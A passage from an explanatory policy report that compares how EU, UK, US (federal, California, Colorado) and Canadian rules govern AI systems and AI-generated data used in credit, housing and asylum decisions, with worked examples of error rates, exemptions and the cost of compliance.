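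The judgment covers only automated decisions, but Article 86 of the AI Act may help people whose cases a person decided. It lets them ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*, 2026). The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system, whether or not a person was also involved. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

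In practice, nobody can use Article 86 until 2 December 2027. The amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though not the article itself, so for now the article covers no systems. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on the original proposal, describes the effect of a delay in the same way.

Even after that date, the amended Act will cover high-risk systems already in use only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A lender that launches a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to give applicants an explanation under Article 86.

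In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, says it wants deployers to give these explanations without waiting for a request. It sees an explanation as the first step towards a complaint to the national authority that enforces the Act. It also hopes that explanations will expose biased data and poor testing, which is optimistic because Article 86 doesn't mention training data or test results.

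People also need an authority to complain to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that only a limited number of countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the European Commission of their contact points.

### US credit law

In the United States, the worker could find out why the lender refused her, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, reasons such as "you did not reach the required score" or "you did not meet our internal standards" are not specific enough. The UK lender's letter about its "lending criteria" would therefore not satisfy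 the regulation.

If the reason was "not employed", she would recognise the mistake immediately. But the Act doesn't entitle her to the summary, the recording or a fresh decision.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her more rights if the false statement came from a credit bureau or another company that compiles reports on consumers. The lender must tell her which company supplied the report, and she can get a free copy and dispute it. The company normally has 30 days to investigate. It must then correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. At her request, it must also notify recipients she names who got the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if they got it for employment purposes.

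The rule on unverifiable information would be especially useful for generated records. If a reporting company had deleted the source material and couldn't confirm the statement another way, it would have to remove the statement, so the loss of evidence wouldn't count against her. But the Act generally doesn't treat a lender's summary of its own call with a customer as a consumer report, so this process wouldn't cover the summary of the warehouse worker's call unless the false statement had also reached a credit bureau.

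### Faults that don't appear in anyone's file

All these rights work best when a person can point to an error in her own record. They do little for a self-employed delivery driver whose file is correct but whose lender trained its model on misleading synthetic borrower records. The lender might truthfully tell her that the model would have approved her if she had been an employee. She still couldn't tell whether drivers like her really default more often or whether the synthetic records were wrong. A US refusal letter citing "irregular income" would leave her with the same doubt.

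She can't fix the training data either. The ICO says people can have rights over their own records in a training set, even without names attached, if the organisation can single them out. So if the generator learned from one of her old loans, she might get an error in that record corrected. But correcting one record among thousands would barely change the model, and she has no right to correct the records of borrowers who don't exist. The women whose résumés Amazon's recruiting software marked down, a case Cofone and colleagues discuss, would have had a similar problem, because their own résumés could have been accurate.

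A fault like this becomes visible only across many cases. Suppose a sound model would wrongly refuse 20% of drivers who would repay, and the faulty one refuses 35%. Of every 35 such drivers the faulty model refuses, about 15 are refused because of the fault, but nothing in their files shows which 15. If ten drivers who would repay compared their results and found four refusals, they would learn little, because a sound model would refuse four or more out of ten about one time in eight. Among 400 such drivers, a sound model would refuse about 80 and the faulty one about 140, a difference far too large to be chance. Drivers cannot collect 400 such cases themselves, but the lender or an auditor could by testing the model on drivers whose repayment records they know.

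Individual challenges can still give an early warning. The ICO's draft advises organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent reversals may indicate a faulty system. But the people who complain aren't a representative sample. If a lender refuses 600 applicants, 12 challenge the decision and six of them win, the lender wasn't necessarily wrong about half of the 600. Those who win may mostly have found an obvious false fact, while the drivers had nothing to point to and never complained. The lender should respond to the six reversals by checking a random sample of the 588 unchallenged refusals, with enough drivers in it to compare them with other applicants.

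Outside bodies can demand evidence that individuals can't get. Under the amended Article 77 of the EU AI Act, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the authority that enforces the Act, which must request it from the developer or deployer if necessary. Consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective actions under the Act since 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Both powers should become more useful in December 2027, when developers of high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment must start keeping the required technical documentation. In the UK, the data protection regulator can demand information from an organisation and audit how it uses personal data, but the driver can't make the regulator do so.

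## How should safeguards vary with the use and the stakes?

The same language model can draft the minutes of a staff meeting and summarise the file of a family waiting for public housing, but a mistake in the summary could keep the family from getting a home. Safeguards should get stricter as mistakes become more harmful, harder to undo and harder to catch. Lawmakers broadly accept this, but they disagree about whether a system still needs special safeguards when a person makes the final decision.

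### What should change the safeguards

The severity and reversibility of a mistake matter most. A lender that wrongly refuses a loan can offer it a month later, though the delay does the borrower some harm. A government that sends an asylum claimant back to the people who threatened her may never be able to put that right. If nobody can undo a mistake, the safeguards have to work before the decision, and a right to complain afterwards is a poor substitute.

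Safeguards should also depend on how much weight the generated data carries in the decision. If a generated score supplies five points out of 100 in a housing application, an error in it will rarely change who gets a flat. If the landlord offers flats in order of that score, any error near the cut-off can change who gets one. An organisation can measure the data's influence by redoing a sample of old decisions without it and counting how many change.

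Some generated data is easier to check than the rest. A reviewer can look up a date in a transcript but can't look up whether a family will fall behind with its rent, so predictions need more testing before anyone uses them.

An organisation has to do more of the checking when the people affected are less able to object. A mortgage applicant with a refusal letter and access to an ombudsman can do some of it herself, but an unconscious patient or a detained claimant who has never seen her summary can't.

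Finally, safeguards should vary with scale. A national tool that misjudges single mothers harms far more of them than an official with the same fault, whose decisions affect only her own caseload. Testing a national tool also costs less per person, since one good test covers every case.

A rough formula combines several of these factors:

wrong outcomes left standing = N × e × w × (1 − c).

Suppose there are 10,000 cases, 5% have an error in the generated data, each error has a 20% chance of changing the decision, and someone corrects 30% of the wrong decisions in time. That would leave 70 people with the wrong outcome. Halving the error rate would reduce that to 35, and so would raising the share of wrong decisions corrected in time to 65%.

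The formula leaves out severity, although 70 deportations do far more harm than 70 late parking permits. Organisations also seldom know w or c. Until they measure both, it is safer to assume that errors change decisions and go uncorrected.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

For the EU AI Act, lawmakers weighed these factors in advance and listed the uses they consider high-risk in Annex III, so the Act mostly doesn't require organisations to weigh them case by case. The annex's eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and the examination of asylum claims.

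A fixed list is predictable, but its boundaries are arbitrary. It covers life and health insurance but not car insurance, so it would probably exclude the insurer in the ICO's example, which uses drivers' social media posts to set their premiums.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies the duties for listed uses from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Four articles matter most for generated data.

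Article 10 requires developers to train, validate and test their systems on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also examine the data for biases and gaps, and state their assumptions about what it is supposed to measure. These duties suit synthetic data well. The lender that generated 4,800 self-employed borrowers from the records of accountants and dentists would have to explain why those borrowers represent delivery drivers. But Article 10 sets no minimum number of real test cases.

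Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The article doesn't set a share of errors they must catch, so a system could meet these design requirements even if its reviewers did no better than the doctors who sent faulty messages to patients.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also tell affected people about the system, though this duty has the gaps described earlier.

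Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. They must describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Other private employers that use AI to rank job applicants don't have to do this assessment.

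For most of the listed uses, developers certify their own compliance before launch. No one outside the company has to review the test results until a regulator asks for them.

### Synthetic data in the search for bias

To find out whether a model treats disabled people or ethnic minorities worse, a developer usually needs to know who belongs to these groups. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such sensitive data. Article 4a of the amended AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

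Developers may use sensitive data to find and correct bias only if they can't do so effectively with "other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it on, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why other data wouldn't work. The rule used to be in Article 10 and covered only developers of high-risk systems. The European Union has extended it to deployers and to developers of other AI systems, but doesn't require them to look for bias. The rule already applies, so developers can use it to prepare for 2027.

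Article 4a therefore requires a developer to consider synthetic data first, but it doesn't treat a test on synthetic data as sufficient, and in many cases the test won't be. Andrey and colleagues found that one generator reduced accuracy far more for some groups than for others, so a gap between groups in synthetic data may come from the generator, and a real gap may disappear.

This is hard to prove in a particular case. A developer might find a two-point gap between ethnic groups on synthetic applicants and a nine-point gap on real ones, which would show that the synthetic test had failed. But to measure the gap on real applicants, the developer would already have used the sensitive data it was seeking permission to use. Regulators could avoid this problem by accepting published evidence about the type of generator, or a small test on people who have agreed to take part.

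### Could a tool that only summarises escape these duties?

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The developer decides whether its own system qualifies for this exemption.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say these exemptions must be read narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. Translating an application for benefits, indexing and searching all count as preparation, but a recommendation or an evaluation of the case does not. The impact on the later assessment must be very low.

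Two of the draft's examples are about summaries. In one, a tool summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The European Commission would exempt this tool because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. In the other, a tool transcribes and summarises a conversation with someone applying for public assistance. The Commission would exempt this tool too, as long as the official was present and can check the summary.

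If an EU country adopted a tool like the Home Office's for asylum interviews, its developer could rely on the medical example as long as officials had to read the relevant parts of the transcript. The other example would be harder to rely on when the official deciding the claim hadn't conducted the interview.

Other parts of the draft point towards treating the tool as high-risk. A system that sorts material into "useful" and "less useful" doesn't perform a narrow procedural task, and a tool for filing visa documents loses its exemption if it hides any of them. A model that reduces 50 pages to one has to judge what is useful and leave the rest out. Omitting the second threat against a claimant could greatly affect the assessment. The instruction to review "relevant information" doesn't solve this, because an official who uses the summary to decide which passages are relevant won't look for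 the one it left out.

So such a tool could be exempt, but the case for exempting it is weak. The final guidelines would be stronger if they called for evidence that summaries don't change decisions. A developer could give some officials the summary and the transcript, and others only the transcript. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 50% to 55%, the developer would need nearly 1,600 decisions in each group. That is a lot for a small developer but manageable for a national asylum agency using old cases.

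The draft also leaves unclear how much human involvement affects whether a system is high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) says the Act has no exemption for systems with a "human in the loop", and the European Commission says a developer can't make its system low-risk simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. Yet both summary examples depend on what the official is supposed to do, and experiments on reviewers suggest that people often do less than their instructions require.

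#### Profiling and linked systems

A system can't use the exemption if it profiles people, which under the GDPR means evaluating them automatically. A tool that only repeats a claimant's age and number of children doesn't profile her, but one designed to add "her account is inconsistent" or "she seemed evasive" probably does, because it assesses her reliability.

Much depends on what the developer intended. If the developer instructs the tool to give a view on credibility, it will be hard to deny that the tool profiles people. If the developer asks only for facts and the tool sometimes adds a judgement, the developer can call that a malfunction. A regulator would need to see both the instructions and a sample of real summaries.

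A developer can also lose the exemption by connecting tools. If the joint output of several systems materially influences a decision, the European Commission treats them as one system, so a summary tool that feeds a risk score is high-risk along with the score. General chatbots can also be high-risk. If a developer markets one for a broad range of purposes and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. A council that repurposes a chatbot to rank housing applicants may take on the developer's duties.

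The duties in Articles 10, 14, 26 and 27 don't apply to an exempt tool. Its developer only has to document why it thinks the tool isn't high-risk and register the tool in an EU database. The July amendment removed the summary of that reasoning from the database entry. Regulators can still demand the full assessment, reclassify the tool and impose a fine, but a claimant's lawyer has less information.

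None of this guidance is final. The European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), invited comments until 23 July and still describes the text as a draft awaiting adoption. The Commission also notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government scores each system instead of relying on a list of uses. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes support at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. The directive would probably cover a tool that summarises applicants' files for that officer.

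The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an assessment and publish the results before putting a system into production. The department must update the assessment if the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers place the system at a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). The lower levels are meant for effects that are brief and easy to undo.

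At levels 1 and 2, the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels 3 and 4 a person must make the final decision. Outside experts must also review any system at level 2 or above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The law firm Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that departments must test the data for unintended bias and let people challenge decisions.

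The scoring has a weakness near the boundaries between levels. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk gets a 15% cut in the system's risk score. Level 3 starts just above 50%, so the cut can move a system that scores 58% down to level 2, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Some of the points reward useful measures, such as testing the data. But the department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire, and good documentation doesn't make a wrong refusal easier to reverse.

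### California, Colorado and US federal agencies

California's rules come from its privacy regulator and apply mainly to businesses. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces humans in making significant decisions. These include decisions on jobs, finance, housing and education, according to the National Law Review. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

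California's rules on automated decisionmaking don't cover a decision if a person is sufficiently involved. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other information, and have the authority to make or change the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. This is similar to the UK's idea of meaningful human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its definition of automated decisionmaking technology after broad criticism of earlier drafts, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025).

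In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which was due to take effect that June, with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law covers tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), so it can apply to a tool that only assists a person. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

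The remaining duties cover transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, 2026). Colorado's attorney general must also adopt disclosure rules by the day the law takes effect (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions for US federal agencies in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the National Law Review reports. An AI-generated summary could meet that test if the official making the decision reads little else. Agencies must test high-impact AI and assess its impact before use, according to ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025). They must also keep monitoring it and provide human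 oversight, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

| Scheme | Who must comply | Does it cover a system that only assists a person? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers | Yes, for a listed use, unless Article 6(3) exempts it | From 2 December 2027 |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Yes | Already applies |
| California's rules | Businesses | Not if the person's involvement meets the test | From 1 January 2027 |
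| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Yes, if it materially influences the decision | From 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Yes, if its output is a principal basis for the decision | Issued April 2025 |

### A housing score under three schemes

Suppose a city landlord has 300 flats to let and 4,000 applicants. An AI system, trained partly on synthetic tenant data, gives each applicant a suitability score from 0 to 100 based on income, household size, current housing and past tenancies. A housing officer makes the offers. A mother of two in temporary accommodation scores 41, which puts her far down the list.

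In the EU, this system is high-risk. The European Commission gives almost the same example, a system that ranks applicants for social housing by eligibility, urgency and priority. The officer's role doesn't change the classification, and because the score profiles people, the developer can't claim an exemption. The developer would have to show that its training data, including the synthetic tenants, suited the people on the waiting list. The landlord would have to assign a trained overseer, assess the effect on fundamental rights and tell the mother about the system. She could also ask for an explanation under Article 86.

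Canada's directive wouldn't apply to a city landlord, because it sets rules for federal departments. If a federal department ran the scheme, it would have to score the system first. Missing out on a home is serious and may take years to put right, so level 3 seems appropriate. At that level, a person would have to make every final decision, and outside experts would have to review the system. If the points for reducing risk brought the system down to level 2, the expert review would still be required, but the system could turn the mother down on its own.

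California's rules wouldn't apply to the city either, because it isn't a business. They could apply to a large private landlord using the same score, depending on how its staff worked. If an officer who understood the score read every file and could change the order, the rules on automated decisions wouldn't apply. Reading all 4,000 files at ten minutes each would take about 667 hours. Reading only the 600 highest-scoring files would take 100 hours, but the system would have refused the other 3,400 applicants on its own. For those refusals, the landlord would need to assess the risks beforehand, give notice, explain its use of the score on request, and let applicants opt out or appeal to a person.

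| | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| City landlord | Must comply | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme |
| Large private landlord | Depends on whether the score assesses creditworthiness | Outside the scheme | Must comply if the score replaces human judgement |
| Checks on the system | Representative data, tests for bias, rights assessment | Published assessment, tests for bias, expert review | Risk assessment |
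| Human role | Trained overseer who can override the score | At level 3, a person makes the final decision | Not compulsory, but enough of it takes the decision outside the rules |
| What the applicant gets | Notice and an explanation | Notice, an explanation and a way to challenge | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal |

The EU's listed use for benefits and services covers only public authorities and those acting for them. To be covered, a private landlord's score would have to count as credit scoring, and a score for noise complaints or tidiness might not. This difference between public and private landlords is hard to justify from the applicant's point of view, since she needs a home either way.

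The deeper difference is in how they treat human review. In the EU and at Canada's higher levels, it is required in addition to testing. In California, it can replace the other safeguards. California's approach has some value because it gives landlords a reason to let officers read files properly. But if the synthetic tenant data made the model score families in temporary accommodation too low, an officer reading one file at a time would be unlikely to notice. The landlord could then avoid the rules by reviewing every file, without fixing the fault.

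### Cost and delay

Businesses object that strict rules cost too much and slow down useful systems. Colorado rewrote its law after years of talks in which technology companies warned that the 2024 version would drive firms out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026). The European Union said it delayed its own rules because the technical standards explaining how to comply and the national bodies meant to check compliance were both late, which made the burden heavier than lawmakers had expected.

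The cost objection is strongest for small organisations. Suppose testing and assessing a housing score costs €200,000 and the system runs for five years. A landlord with 4,000 applicants a year would pay €10 per application, but one with 100 would pay €400. This is a good argument for having the developer do most of the testing once and share the results, so that each landlord checks only how its own applicants differ, but a much weaker argument for not testing at all.

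Delay can also hurt applicants. If a sound score would get families out of temporary accommodation sooner, every month spent on compliance keeps some of them there. But the landlord can't know the score is sound until someone has tested it, and a faulty one would send the wrong families to the back of the queue. The landlord could limit the delay by testing the score on past applicants whose tenancies it already knows about, while officers keep allocating flats as before.

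Postponing the rules also leaves people without their protection for longer. The EU's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, and public authorities will have until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line. A city that already scores 4,000 applicants a year could score 16,000 people between those dates without having to meet the duties, provided it didn't significantly change the system's design.

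When lawmakers reduce safeguards, which ones they remove matters as much as how many. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado dropped the duty to carry out impact assessments, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state kept notice and human review, which can help someone whose file contains a false statement but do little about a badly trained model.

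Some changes in the EU's July amendment save staff time without removing the test on real people. A deployer can reuse parts of its data protection assessment in its rights assessment, and smaller developers can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. A lawmaker who wanted to cut further could exempt tools whose errors are minor and easy to reverse, such as one that drafts appointment reminders, but keep the testing duty for scores used to decide who gets a home.
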